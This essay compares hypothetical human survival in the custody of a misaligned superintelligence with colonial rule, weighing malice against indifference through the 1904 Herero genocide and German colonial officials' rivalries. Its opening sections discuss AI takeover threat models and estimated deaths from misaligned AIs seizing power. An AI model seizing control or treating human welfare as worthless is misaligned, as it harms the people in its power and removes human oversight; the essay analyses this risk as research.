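# Hatred, revenge and status-seeking in colonial atrocities, and whether an AI without them would be a less cruel custodian

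## Malice, indifference and the idea of humans in the custody of an AI

AI custody is a possible future in which humans survive, but an artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share their values controls their territory, resources and choices. Nobody has lived under such a regime, and people often compare it to colonial rule. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who in 2024 likened the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors, and warns that humans may become a "subjugated species". Other writers use the example of the British in Australia, who took the land of small, scattered communities and treated their institutions as negligible.

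The comparison with colonial rule may overstate how bad life under an AI would be, because colonial soldiers, officials and settlers had human passions that an AI might lack. They hated, took revenge, panicked, looked down on the people they ruled and competed with each other for standing. This objection assumes that these passions caused most of the killing, that an AI would lack them, and that a ruler without them would treat its subjects better. The third assumption is separate from the others and needs its own argument.

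A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that go against its developers' intentions. These goals need not be wicked. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips and which can do so on a vast scale. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, uses "takeover" only for cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, excluding any power they gain through deals with humans that they largely honour. Any humans who survived such a takeover would then be in the AIs' custody.

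Many writers expect that nobody would survive an AI takeover. Thompson (2025), an economist, calls this the conventional wisdom and disputes it with a model in which an acquisitive superintelligence holds back from taking everything because it gains from what humans produce. Greenblatt gives different reasons why an AI might spare humans. It might care about them very slightly, or some other power might compensate it for sparing them, and doing so would take very little of its resources. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, with about a one in four chance of extinction. He also calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are worth little as forecasts, but they are a reason to consider the case in which humans survive in an AI's custody.

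In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote what became a standard line on AI motives: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." He added that people are made of atoms which it could use for something else. In a later version, which Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, he said that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI could have made something else out of the same matter. Yudkowsky was warning about extinction, but his remark also counts against the hopeful view of AI custody, since he grants that the AI would have no hatred and still expects it to kill. Greenblatt's guesses also support this concern. He gives industrial expansion, which would kill people as a by-product, about a 15% chance of causing extinction, compared with about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing.

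### Anger, hatred and contempt

Malice means wanting someone to suffer or be destroyed for its own sake. One form is hatred, a lasting wish that a person or group should not exist or should come to ruin. Another is revenge, which repays an injury or humiliation by harming the people responsible or their whole group.

Aristotle drew nearly the same distinction in the *Rhetoric*, for public speakers to use. He says anger follows an offence against oneself and is directed at a particular person. It fades with time and can give way to pity. Hatred does not fade with time, and it needs no offence, because people can hate others for what they take their character to be. They can also hate a whole class, such as thieves or informers. An angry man wants the offender to feel pain in return, whereas a hater wants his victim to cease to exist and does not mind whether he feels anything.

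Revenge requires a living victim who understands why he is suffering. Aristotle cites Homer's Odysseus, who would not have felt avenged if the Cyclops had not known who blinded him and why. Aristotle also observes that people stop being angry at someone who has died, because the dead feel nothing. A ruler who wants revenge has a reason to keep his subjects alive and make them suffer, but may eventually decide that they have suffered enough, whereas a ruler who hates them has no reason to stop while any remain. Colonial reprisals have features of both revenge and hatred, since soldiers who respond to an attack by killing anyone they find from the same people are acting on a grievance but choosing their victims by group.

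Much violence does not require malice. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Hobbes used "diffidence" in its old sense of distrust, which *Hobbes on Civil Conversation* (Skinner, 2018) describes as prompting people to anticipate assaults. Gain and safety are the usual aims of instrumental violence, which is harm done to serve another goal, such as land, labour or protection from attack.

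Fear is among the passions that an AI might lack, but Hobbes gives a reason to doubt that its absence would matter much. He argues that where nobody can trust anybody, the most reasonable way to be secure is to master others before they can attack. A calm person would reach that conclusion as readily as a frightened one. But the reasoning depends on a threat, and Hobbes started from a rough equality in which the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. An AI in the middle of taking power might well be in that position, but one that had already won would not, unless humans could still build a rival to it.

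Glory is harder to classify. Status-seeking is acting to gain or defend rank in the eyes of others, including rivals on one's own side. Hobbes writes that people who seek glory take offence at "a word, a smile, a different opinion", and hurt those who undervalue them to extort respect from them and, by example, from everyone else. An AI might not be sensitive to slights in this way. But making an example of someone is also a method of control, and a ruler who cared nothing for honour could still use it.

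That leaves contempt, the belief that a group ranks so low that its suffering counts for little. Aristotle treats it as one kind of slighting, alongside spite and insolence. The contemptuous man only thinks the other person unimportant, while the spiteful man thwarts the other's wishes with nothing to gain for himself, and the insolent man shames him for the pleasure of feeling superior. Contempt on its own is therefore not malicious, as spite and insolence are. Hobbes left feeling out of his definition altogether, writing in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, that people "contemn" whatever they neither desire nor hate.

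### Motives as weights on another's welfare

A little arithmetic makes these distinctions easier to keep apart. Suppose that an agent judges outcomes like this:

value to the agent = its own gain + *w* × the other party's welfare

The weight *w* stands for the agent's attitude to the other party. If *w* is positive, the agent cares about the other. If it is zero, the agent is indifferent and gives no weight to how the other fares. If it is negative, the agent is malicious and counts the other's loss as a gain.

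If an act brings the agent a gain *g* and harms the other party by *h*, the agent will do it whenever *g* is greater than *w* × *h*. If *h* is 10, an agent with a weight of 0.5 acts only when it gains more than 5. An indifferent agent acts for any gain, however small. An agent with a weight of −0.5 acts even when it gains nothing, and will accept any loss smaller than 5 to do so.

Malice, then, adds harm that doesn't benefit the perpetrator or leaves him worse off. An indifferent agent may still do any harm that benefits it. It may also let people in its power die or suffer by withholding what they need, because relief takes resources and the agent gives no weight to the lives relief would save.

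After an injury, a person seeking revenge gives the other's welfare a negative weight, which may rise again once he feels repaid. A status-seeker values the gap between himself and the other, so he can gain by lowering the other as well as by raising himself. When the other is a fellow officer, the colonised suffer because the two use them to compete, even if nobody wishes them ill. Contempt moves the weight given to another's welfare towards zero, whether it would otherwise have been positive or negative.

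Contempt is therefore close to indifference, which weakens the objection to the colonial comparison. If a ruler loses his hatred or his wish for revenge, the weight he gives his subjects' suffering rises, though perhaps only to zero. If he loses his contempt, the weight rises only if the contempt was suppressing some fellow feeling. An AI with no fellow feeling to suppress would give their suffering zero weight even if it didn't believe that anyone ranked above anyone else. If colonisers did most of their damage because they gave the suffering of the colonised almost no weight, an AI that gave it none would be no improvement.

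A coloniser's contempt, unlike plain indifference, can turn into vengefulness as soon as the colonised resist. People expect respect from those they consider their inferiors, as Aristotle noted, and a slight from someone of no account makes them especially angry. An indifferent AI would treat resistance only as an obstacle. Whether its subjects would fare any better than the colonised depends on the easiest way to remove that obstacle, which is sometimes to kill people.

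A single weight is a simplification. It does not capture hatred in Aristotle's sense well, because that hatred concerns the other's existence more than his pain, and a hater might be content if the other disappeared painlessly. A weight above zero also leaves open what the agent cares about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks niceness includes giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so that their not wanting to die is in itself a reason not to kill them. The paperclip maximiser gives those preferences no intrinsic weight. But an agent that values welfare can also fail Carlsmith's test. He points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power might use the atoms of existing people to produce pleasure more efficiently.

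Even a friend, in Aristotle's account, wishes the other person what the friend *believes* to be good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues similarly that an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit its other preferences, much as conservation-minded humans might edit agonising parasites out of nature. That kind of care is above zero on the scale, but few people would want to receive it.

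### The counterfactual test and its limits

One can estimate how much a motive explains by asking, in each case, what would have happened if that motive had been absent and everything else had been the same. Killing that brought the perpetrators land, labour or safety would probably have happened without malice. Killing that continued when it gained them nothing, or that destroyed workers they needed, is better evidence of malice, though the perpetrators may instead have misjudged the danger or been competing for the status that killing earned them.

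The test has trouble with mixed motives. Suppose a commander wanted both revenge and security, and either would have been enough for him to order a massacre. Removing just one motive would not have prevented the massacre, so neither counts as responsible under the test. The condition that all else stay the same is also artificial, because motives strengthen each other. Hatred makes an enemy look more dangerous than he is. Hobbes noticed that people who conquer for pleasure force their more modest neighbours to conquer for safety, so anyone who imagines the first group without its vanity should also imagine the second with less fear.

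Perpetrators explain their motives to superiors, courts or a public at home, often after the fact. Military necessity usually sounds better than rage, so their accounts are likely to understate malice, although they could overstate it where the public wanted vengeance. Attributions of motive can also be loose. Aristotle closed his chapter on hatred by telling speakers that, when it was disputed whether an act came from anger or hatred, they could attribute it to whichever they preferred. Most of the surviving documents are the colonisers' own, so they are a better guide to what officials ordered and claimed than to what the victims saw. Conduct therefore deserves more trust than stated reasons: who the targets were, whether the killing went on after resistance ended, and what the perpetrators lost by it.

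Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing counts as genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion, and attack its members because they belong to it. Intent is what the perpetrators set out to do, which is distinct from their motive for doing it. Someone who sets out to destroy a people to take its land can meet the definition without hating anyone, so a finding of genocide does not by itself establish that hatred was the cause.

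## The Herero war of 1904: from suppressing a revolt to extermination

The Herero were cattle-keepers who lived in the middle of German South West Africa, a settler colony that is now Namibia. They rose against German rule in January 1904, and by October the German commander had ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man they met and to drive the women and children back into a desert. Most historians call this genocide, but they disagree about when the campaign became one of extermination and why. Their rival explanations are wounded pride, military doctrine, racial ideology and land, so the war is a less plain case of killing out of hatred than it first appears. The counterfactual test has to tell these motives apart.

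### Land, settlers and the rising of January 1904

Germans thought South West Africa was their only colony with a climate suited to permanent settlement. Farmers there needed a lot of land, and according to Washington Monthly's *Heart of Dunkelheit* (2011), the Herero and their neighbours the Nama lived on the best of it, much of it a well-watered plateau between two deserts. The Herero had long resisted selling land outright. Wolfgang Werner, in Eckl, Häussler and Akawa's *An Unresolved Issue* (2024), dates the end of their undisputed control to 1897. Zimmerer's *From Windhoek to Auschwitz?* (2024) traces the war to growing seizures of Herero land and to the frauds, rapes and murders that Africans suffered under German rule.

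The governor, Theodor Leutwein, did not deny this. In June 1904 he told Lothar von Trotha, the general who had replaced him in command, that "murder and manslaughter" had been everyday events before the war, a Sunday afternoon entertainment for the settlers. Trotha noted in his diary that he found this plausible, but he had no interest in looking into causes and wanted a "remorseless war against the mob".

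The shooting began on 11 or 12 January 1904 at Okahandja, a small town in the centre of the colony. Nobody has established who fired first. Zimmerer suspects that a German lieutenant, the district chief, provoked the fight, while Gewald (2003), in *The Herero genocide*, blames fear, misunderstanding and self-fulfilling fantasies. The colonial army was busy with a smaller conflict in the south, and within days the Herero held the whole centre except the military posts. They plundered farms and killed 123 Germans. Their leaders had told them to spare women, children and missionaries, and they nearly always did, sometimes escorting them to German settlements.

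Settlers heard a different story, in which the Herero had murdered and mutilated hundreds of men, women and children. Tilman Dedering, who studied the settler press for the volume by Eckl and colleagues, found that it described Africans as "unhinged black savages and cannibals" alongside long lists naming dead and wounded soldiers. He claims that such talk made extreme violence easier to imagine and defend, but not that it led directly to genocide. The same newspapers advocated breaking up African societies to use their members as cheap labour, which required keeping them alive.

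In the first months of the war, before there was any plan for revenge, settlers and newly landed soldiers massacred Herero in vengeance. The massacres drove groups that had stayed out of the fighting to join it. In February a missionary reported talk everywhere of hanging the Herero or shooting them "to the very last man".

### The demand for annihilation

Newspapers in Germany called for a war of annihilation, which could mean killing a people or destroying it as a political body. Matthias Häussler, a historical sociologist who edited Trotha's diary with Andreas Eckl, argues in his chapter of *An Unresolved Issue* that the public wanted at least the second. On 23 February, Leutwein warned Berlin against "ill-considered voices" who wished to see the Herero wiped out. He doubted that anyone could exterminate sixty or seventy thousand people, and he wanted them as labourers and small cattle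 breeders. But he also wanted them "politically dead", disarmed and confined to reservations just large enough for their needs.

The public criticised Leutwein because it suspected him of talking to the enemy. When a rumour spread that he had contacted Samuel Maharero, the paramount chief of the Herero, he explained that he had only pretended to negotiate, to find out the strength and position of the enemy's forces. This did not satisfy his critics. One German newspaper described any such dealings as a slap in the face, because negotiating meant recognising the Herero as a legitimate party to a war. His superiors then ordered him to demand unconditional surrender and not to open talks without the Kaiser's approval. In May they took the command away from him.

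Kaiser Wilhelm II personally chose Trotha. A Bavarian official in Berlin reported that he did so against the advice of the Chancellor, the war minister, the army's chief of staff and the head of the colonial department. Trotha later wrote that he had received no instructions, and that the Kaiser had only said he expected him to put down the rising "with all means" and report on its causes afterwards.

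On the voyage out, Trotha declared martial law and allowed officers to shoot armed rebels without trial. In the same order he threatened to prosecute soldiers who punished Africans on their own initiative. Zimmerer thinks Trotha was trying both to stop the private massacres and to make shooting anyone who resisted a regular method of war. When Leutwein urged him to negotiate because the colony would need Herero labour, Trotha replied that in a white settler colony the whites should do the work.

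### Waterberg and the pursuit into the Omaheke

By August most of the Herero had gathered with their families and cattle at the Waterberg, which had good water and lay on the edge of the Omaheke, a large semi-desert. Kalb writes in *Access and Destruction* that they were waiting for the war to end, and Zimmerer thinks they expected the sort of peace offer that Leutwein used to make. Trotha wanted to surround them and win the war in a single battle. He had prison camps planned for 8,000 captives, which Zeller, in *Matthias Häussler's 'The Genocide of the Herero War, Emotion and Extreme Violence'*, finds hard to reconcile with a plan to kill everyone.

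The battle took place on 11 August. The Germans won the fighting, but their encirclement failed, and most of the Herero broke out eastwards into the Omaheke. Trotha reported a victory to Berlin and sent his troops after the Herero.

German units pursued the Herero from one waterhole to the next. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who commanded one of the columns, described finding heaps of cattle that had reached the wells with their last strength and died before they could drink. The Herero had dug frantically for water, found less and less of it, and lost nearly all their herds and very many people. Another officer, Maximilian Bayer, wrote of shots among the thorn bushes whenever a patrol came upon stragglers.

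Some of this killing had little to do with Trotha's orders. Grawe (2023), reviewing *The Herero Genocide*, praises Häussler's book for showing how ordinary soldiers helped drive the extermination. They had come to fight people they believed inferior, and the campaign had gone badly. Fear, bitterness and frustration gave them reasons to keep killing when the people they faced were mostly old men, women and children. Trotha's threat to prosecute unauthorised violence applied only outside combat, and soldiers pursuing people through thick bush could easily call a killing combat.

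Estorff repeatedly told Trotha that the Herero had been punished enough, and he proposed taking them back. On 23 September Trotha wrote in his diary that Estorff only wanted to negotiate because he hoped to become governor, and added: "Everything will be shot dead! – Basta!" In his memoirs Estorff called Trotha's policy "as foolish as it was cruel".

### The October proclamation

In early October, at a waterhole on the edge of the Omaheke, Trotha issued a proclamation to the Herero people. Zimmerer dates it to 2 October and cites the copy in the German colonial office's files under that date. The deputy governor used the same date in a 1905 letter, but Häussler uses 3 October.

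Trotha declared that the Herero were no longer German subjects and had to leave the country. He accused them of murder, robbery and cutting off the ears and noses of wounded soldiers. He offered 5,000 marks for Samuel Maharero and 1,000 for each of the other chiefs. He said his troops would shoot any Herero man in German territory, armed or not. They would no longer take in women and children, but would drive them back to their people or fire on them.

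In a further order, Trotha told his own troops to shoot over the heads of the women and children to make them run. He assumed that the soldiers would take no more male prisoners but would not commit atrocities against women. But the women and children could run only into the Omaheke, and German posts held the waterholes along its western edge. Zimmerer therefore regards the talk of expulsion as camouflage. On 4 October Trotha wrote to Alfred von Schlieffen, the Chief of the General Staff, that "the nation as such must be destroyed", and that if he could not do this by tactical means he would expel the Herero from the country. He called the rising the beginning of a race war and said he did not think he was entitled to negotiate without an explicit order from the Kaiser.

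Trotha asked more than once whether the Kaiser approved of what he was doing, got no answer, and took the silence for consent. In its official history, published in 1906, the army stated openly that the purpose of driving the Herero into the Omaheke was to complete "what German arms had started: the annihilation of the Herero nation".

The policy lasted about two months. On 23 November Schlieffen told the Chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that one could agree with Trotha's intention, but he lacked the power to carry it out. The cordon was too long, typhus and malaria were weakening the troops, and small groups of Herero kept getting through. Nama communities in the south had gone to war with the Germans in October, so the army needed men there. Bülow feared that foreign powers would use the proclamation against Germany. In the second week of December the General Staff instructed Trotha to withdraw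 it. He obeyed at once, described the instruction in his diary as a "supreme act of mercy for the mob", and asked for a new governor because he would not negotiate himself. When survivors surrendered, the authorities sent them to prison camps.

Estimates of how many Herero died in the war and the camps range from about 40,000 to 80,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody had counted the Herero before the war. Zimmerer puts the pre-war population at 70,000 to 80,000, while one missionary who knew the country put it at 50,000 to 60,000. A 1911 census found 15,130 Herero in the colony, and several thousand more may have escaped to British territory. If the missionary was right, roughly 40,000 people are unaccounted for. Gewald believes that at least 80% of the Herero were dead by 1908, which would mean 56,000 to 64,000 deaths if Zimmerer's population estimate is correct.

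### Four explanations and the order of events

Häussler argues that Trotha did not set out to exterminate the Herero and turned to genocide only after his plans had failed and the pursuit had stalled in the sand. Trotha had promised a total victory and could not admit that he had failed to win one against opponents whom he and his public considered inferior. Grawe summarises the book as tracing Trotha's feelings from shame to anger to hatred, and as arguing that the hatred made the campaign genocidal. Zeller adds that, in Häussler's account, Trotha feared looking weak in public and meant the proclamation chiefly as a threat, to make the Herero give up or keep away.

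The 8,000 planned prison places support him, because a commander who had already decided to kill everybody would not expect prisoners. Trotha's diary is harder to reconcile with that view. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Diaries of genocide perpetrator Lothar von Trotha to be published* (2022) explains that his family kept its five volumes largely closed to researchers for decades. The full edition appeared only in 2024. The Namibian's *Trotha's Diary Records Genocidal Intent*, a review of that edition by Zeller, quotes three entries from before the battle. On 1 July Trotha wrote that the natives "must be destroyed, see America". On 16 July he wrote that only rivers of blood would bring peace, and on 3 August that the purpose of the whole war was the "destruction of the whole nation".

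Trotha wrote these sentences in July, so shame at a failure in August cannot explain them. Häussler could answer that "destruction" still meant political destruction, as it did for Leutwein. The last entry allows that reading, but the reference to America is harder to read that way. Häussler has also warned against inferring a plan from violent talk, since Trotha often wrote to impress particular people, but that defence suits Trotha's letters better than a private diary. Trotha seems to have wished for something like extermination early on, while preparing for a battle that would end in mass surrender. When the battle at the Waterberg failed to bring that surrender, he still had the wish. This account gives shame a smaller role than Häussler does, although shame may still explain why Trotha would not take the Herero back when Estorff asked him to.

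In *Absolute Destruction*, Hull (2005) argues that the German army's routines and practices, without effective civilian control, led officers to seek the absolute destruction of the enemy as the only guarantee of security. They had learned from the victory over France in 1870–71 to aim for one annihilating battle. If the battle failed, they pursued the enemy, and if the pursuit failed, they looked for harsher measures. On her account, this escalation did not require a change in any individual's feelings. The sequence from August to October fits this explanation well. So does Schlieffen's letter, in which the head of the army found nothing wrong with Trotha's intention and objected only that Trotha lacked the means to carry it out.

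Zimmerer objects that Hull leaves out ideology, and that Trotha had already rejected Leutwein's case for sparing Herero labour before the Waterberg, when nothing had yet gone wrong. Estorff, a career officer in the same war, faced the same desert and the same enemy but drew the opposite conclusion from Trotha. Unlike Trotha, he had served in the colony for years, and this experience may have weakened the army's habits in him. But in that case, those habits were not enough to determine how an officer would act. Hull's comparison with Britain is more persuasive. British troops were also brutal in the South African War of 1899–1902, but Hull argues that public opinion and eventually the government restrained them. In Germany during the spring of 1904, much of the press was pushing against restraint.

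Zimmerer himself treats racial thinking as the main cause and military setbacks as secondary. He thinks Trotha arrived already obsessed with a coming race war and certain that it would end with the destruction of the Herero, even if he did not know how he would fight it. Kalb likewise attributes Trotha's refusal to talk to a racial hatred widespread among Germans. Both can cite the early diary entries, and their explanation fits the timing better than Häussler's.

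Zimmerer also describes a plan, dating from Leutwein's time, for a colony built on racial hierarchy in which Africans would become a working class with few rights. That plan explains much about German rule but not the extermination, because it depended on Herero workers. Leutwein and Trotha both held the Herero in contempt, but Leutwein wanted to use them, while Trotha thought he could do without them. Contempt made mass killing easier but was not a reason for it. Zeller, who accepts that the diary proves genocidal intent, was surprised to find no evidence of extreme racism in it.

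Jeremy Sarkin, a South African legal scholar who has acted as counsel for the Herero in their claim for reparations, argues in *Germany's Genocide of the Herero* (2011) that the settlers' hunger for land was a main driving force and that the Kaiser himself was behind the extermination. Land helps to explain the war, but it explains the killing in the autumn of 1904 less well, because after the Waterberg the Herero could no longer defend their land and the government could take it without killing them. The government later did take it, and rejected proposals to leave the survivors any. Häussler also points out that the settlers, the soldiers and the Kaiser did not all want the same thing, since many settlers wanted workers as well as farms.

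The Kaiser's involvement is easier to believe, though historians have no written order from him. He picked Trotha over his advisers' objections. Four years earlier he had told troops leaving for China to give no quarter, and Gewald describes him as believing that war was the destiny of nations. But Trotha's repeated requests for approval would make little sense if he already had a clear command to exterminate. He more likely had a vague and violent instruction and tried to live up to it while guessing at what the Kaiser wanted.

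### Trotha's offers to the Nama in 1905

The war in the south allows a rough comparison, because the same commander fought a different enemy there. Hendrik Witbooi, the most influential leader among the Nama, had sent men to help the Germans against the Herero. Some deserted and reported at home that German soldiers had told them they would be next, and in October 1904 Witbooi declared war on the Germans.

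Racism alone probably did not decide how Trotha fought, because he sought terms with the Nama, whom Germans generally valued less than the Herero. Germans at least wanted the Herero as workers, while a settler newspaper called the Nama an unnecessary burden in peacetime. In April 1905 Trotha issued a proclamation that threatened the Nama with the fate of the Herero but promised to spare those who surrendered, except anyone who had killed whites at the start of the rising or ordered such killings. According to a French priest, he sent a missionary to promise one of their best commanders, Jacob Marenke, dignified and generous treatment if he surrendered. When Marenke found the conditions too hard, Trotha authorised his officers to let the rebels keep the cattle they held, but by then a German raid had interrupted the talks and it was too late.

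Trotha tried again to negotiate, this time with Cornelius Fredericks, another Nama leader, who had signalled that he was tired of the war. Trotha sent his own nephew with a letter. A German patrol interrupted these talks too, and the nephew died in the shooting on 14 June. Häussler thinks it unlikely that Trotha would knowingly have put his nephew in such danger, and takes the mission as evidence that Trotha was serious about negotiating.

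Häussler attributes the difference to the Kaiser having personally charged Trotha with crushing the Herero. The southern war broke out after Trotha had left Germany, and he had no such commission for it, so he could treat it as an ordinary war to be ended as soon as possible. Häussler presents this as a hypothesis, and the two cases also differed in other ways. By April 1905 the government had already overruled Trotha once. He was tired, the public was turning against an expensive war, and the Nama were fighting as guerrillas and avoiding the kind of battle he had wanted at the Waterberg. Any of these could have made him more flexible.

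Zimmerer does not accept that Trotha was flexible. He points out that German troops occupied waterholes against the Nama as well, and that those who surrendered went to camps where many of them died. That is a strong objection to calling the southern war humane, but it does not explain why Trotha sent envoys to Marenke and Fredericks when he had refused even to let Estorff talk to the Herero. Prisoners said that the Herero chief Salatiel Kambazembi no longer wanted to fight, yet Trotha had turned him away the year before with the remark "caught together, hanged together". A fixed wish to exterminate Africans would not produce both policies, whereas Trotha's racism allowed him to choose either.

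### Which steps needed vengeance

Whether the violence would have happened without a wish for revenge depends on the month of the campaign. Any German government would have sent troops after the January attacks. The first massacres by settlers and soldiers are the killings most likely to have depended on revenge, since they had no military purpose and brought new enemies into the war. The perpetrators were avenging rumoured atrocities, most of which had not taken place.

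The Germans refused to negotiate in the spring partly out of anger and partly because they believed a great power could not deal with Africans as equals. An officer who had neither motive, but who thought only total victory would make the colony safe, could also have insisted on unconditional surrender, planned the encirclement at the Waterberg and ordered the first pursuit. Removing vengeance would therefore probably have changed little about these steps.

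The desire for victory does not fully explain what Trotha did in October. In the spring the government had told Leutwein to demand unconditional surrender, and by late September the Herero were too weak to offer serious resistance. Someone who only wanted victory would have accepted their surrender. Trotha instead ruled it out, and told his troops to shoot unarmed men and drive away women who came looking for water. He could have had a cold reason for this, since survivors might return and fight again. But the government dealt with that danger another way in December, when it called on the Herero to give themselves up and then imprisoned them. In September, Estorff had seen no need for the killing. Trotha had some motive besides security, whether hatred, fear of disgrace or his idea of what the Kaiser wanted.

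Schlieffen and Bülow stopped Trotha out of national interest, not pity. Schlieffen thought the extermination impracticable, and Bülow thought it would embarrass Germany. Such concerns would hardly have led anyone to begin the policy. The two men acted late, and they spared people only because keeping the Herero out in the desert had become more trouble than letting them in.

The economic damage to the colony supports the same conclusion. Leutwein wrote bitterly that Germany had spent several hundred million marks and used several thousand soldiers on the war. He said the colonial economy rested on mining, cattle and African labour, and that Germany had destroyed all of the cattle and two-thirds of the labour. Farmers remained short of workers until German rule ended in 1915. The deputy governor, who thought that suffering would teach the Herero not to rebel again, conceded in 1905 that so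 many deaths were an economic loss.

In the arithmetic of weights, the mark of malice was harm that leaves the perpetrator poorer. The killing in the autumn of 1904 meets that test for the colony, but Trotha himself did not bear the loss. He put little value on African labour, was not going to farm there, and believed that the one man whose opinion counted expected him to be merciless, so he may have thought he lost nothing by the killing.

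## Status rivalry among German officials: South West Africa and Samoa

Trotha cared what the Kaiser thought of him, and he may also have wanted to defeat Leutwein, who stayed on as governor after losing the military command. In *The Colonial State as a Social Field* (2008), the historical sociologist George Steinmetz argues that competition among officials did much to determine how Germany treated the people it colonised. He sets out to explain why the empire that destroyed the Herero behaved so differently in the western islands of Samoa, in the South Pacific, which it ruled from 1900. Its officials there tried to preserve local custom and took the Samoans' side against the settlers.

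### Why settler interests do not explain the difference

German rule was more violent in South West Africa than in Samoa. Steinmetz takes this as evidence against the theory that colonies with settlers are the most violent because settlers want the land and labour of the people already living there. Samoa had more settlers when Germany annexed it in 1900 than South West Africa had at its annexation in 1884, and Europeans at the time found Samoa more attractive and more profitable. A Hamburg firm had been running plantations there since the 1860s.

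The settler numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the Herero war began twenty years after annexation, and by then the government had deliberately built up a settler society in South West Africa. In Samoa it discouraged further white settlement. A defender of the theory could therefore say that the killing happened where the settlers were by 1904, but would still have to explain why the government wanted settlers in one colony and not the other.

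The way the two governments treated their settlers is better evidence. In South West Africa the army killed most of the people the farmers relied on for labour. In Samoa the planters wanted the government to make Samoans work for them. It refused, banned the sale of Samoan-owned land to foreigners, and brought in Chinese labourers for the plantations. Officials overrode the settlers in both places, with opposite results for the colonised, so settler interests cannot be the whole explanation.

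### Competing to understand "the natives"

Steinmetz borrows the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a field, a setting such as the art world whose members compete for a kind of prestige that may count for little outside it. Among German colonial officials, this prestige came from a reputation for understanding "the natives", which Steinmetz calls ethnographic capital.

He thinks this reputation mattered because officials feared that colonised peoples, many of whom had dealt with missionaries and traders for decades, were switching between European and local ways to escape control. One German specialist complained in 1907 that the "Hottentot", a derogatory name for the Nama, "knows us better than we know him". Officials wanted to hold each people to a single, stable character, and whoever claimed to know that character could claim to know the right policy. The claim also helped officials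 resist interference from Berlin, because they could say that nobody so far away was able to judge.

The competitors brought their rivalries from Germany. The nobility still dominated the diplomatic service and the officer corps but was losing ground to businessmen. A third group, the educated middle class, was based in the universities and the Protestant church. In the colonies, each group judged the colonised by a standard that displayed its own strengths. Noble officers judged them as fighters and stressed force and command, which they regarded as hereditary skills. Educated officials stressed languages and empathy, while investors and settlers judged people by how well they worked. As the groups attacked each other, they stated their views more sharply and had more reason to show them in policy.

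Control of South West Africa passed from one group of German officials to another. Captain Curt von François, who governed from 1891 to 1894, belonged to the military nobility. In April 1893 he told his troops to "destroy the tribe" in a surprise attack on the Witbooi, a Nama community. When he failed to subdue them, the Foreign Office sent Leutwein, a Lutheran minister's son who had attended university and lectured on military tactics. Leutwein called the previous administration brutal and incompetent, and claimed to understand better how Africans thought. He enlisted the Witbooi as soldiers. Military standards returned with the war of 1904, and after 1908 the government valued Africans mainly as labour for the copper and diamond mines.

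Leutwein had not always been the moderate. Steinmetz notes in *The Devil's Handwriting* (2003) that Leutwein raised the idea of "exterminating" the Herero in the mid-1890s. He attributes Leutwein's change of mind partly to conflict with aristocrats in the army and the administration, and to the colony's growing need for labour after 1897. The need for labour alone could explain the change, so Leutwein's case is poor evidence that rivalry made him milder.

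### Trotha against Leutwein

Trotha came from an old noble family and had built his reputation in East Africa and China. When he arrived in June 1904, François's circle supported him against Leutwein. Trotha and Leutwein then each wrote repeatedly to Berlin, claiming that he understood Africans and the other did not.

In May, Leutwein had compared the rising to the Sicilian Vespers, the 1282 revolt in which Sicilians killed their French rulers. Steinmetz considers this comparison a sign of weakness. Historical learning earned respect in Germany, but it did not prove that Leutwein knew the Herero. Trotha presented himself as someone with long experience of Africa. On 4 October, just after his proclamation, he told Schlieffen that his "exact knowledge" of many central African tribes had convinced him that Africans never submitted to treaties, only to force. On 5 November he told Leutwein that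 all African tribes thought alike. He wrote that using force "with blatant terrorism, and even with cruelty, was and is my policy", and promised to annihilate rebellious tribes with "streams of blood and streams of money".

Häussler, in the volume by Eckl and colleagues, points out that such a crude view of Africans contradicts the precise knowledge that Trotha claimed. The contradiction is less odd if Trotha made the claim mainly to gain standing, as Steinmetz believes. Steinmetz stresses that Trotha made his boast in a letter to Leutwein, not in public, and concludes that his "delirious cruelty" was aimed as much at Leutwein as at the Herero. In Steinmetz's reading, Trotha saw Leutwein as one of the middle-class men pushing the nobility out of power, and the escalating conflict between the two best explains why Trotha moved to the most extreme policy available.

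Trotha's diary confirms that he badly wanted to win. In early November he and Leutwein quarrelled over whether the enemy had offered to submit, and both appealed to Berlin. On 8 November, still without an answer, Trotha wrote that Berlin could recall him instead if it wanted to spare Leutwein. Three days later he noted that he had won, that he was all-powerful for the time being, and that Friedrich von Lindequist would become governor. Leutwein left the colony that month, and Trotha took over his work.

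In September, before the proclamation, Trotha said that Estorff wanted talks only in order to become governor. This remark is better evidence than the November letters because it shows Trotha treating mercy as a way to compete for office when he could still have chosen mercy himself. But he may have questioned Estorff's motives simply to avoid answering his argument. Estorff also fits the theory poorly, since he was a noble officer himself.

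### Samoa under Wilhelm Solf

Wilhelm Solf, the governor of German Samoa from 1900 to 1911, came from the educated middle class and had his own quarrel with the nobility. In his first post abroad, at the German consulate in Calcutta, he worked under Baron Edmund von Heyking, who attacked him for taking part in the Asiatic Society of Bengal, a meeting place for British scholars of Sanskrit. Solf lost the post, but his family could afford to let him take a law degree, and he returned to government service as a judge in German East Africa.

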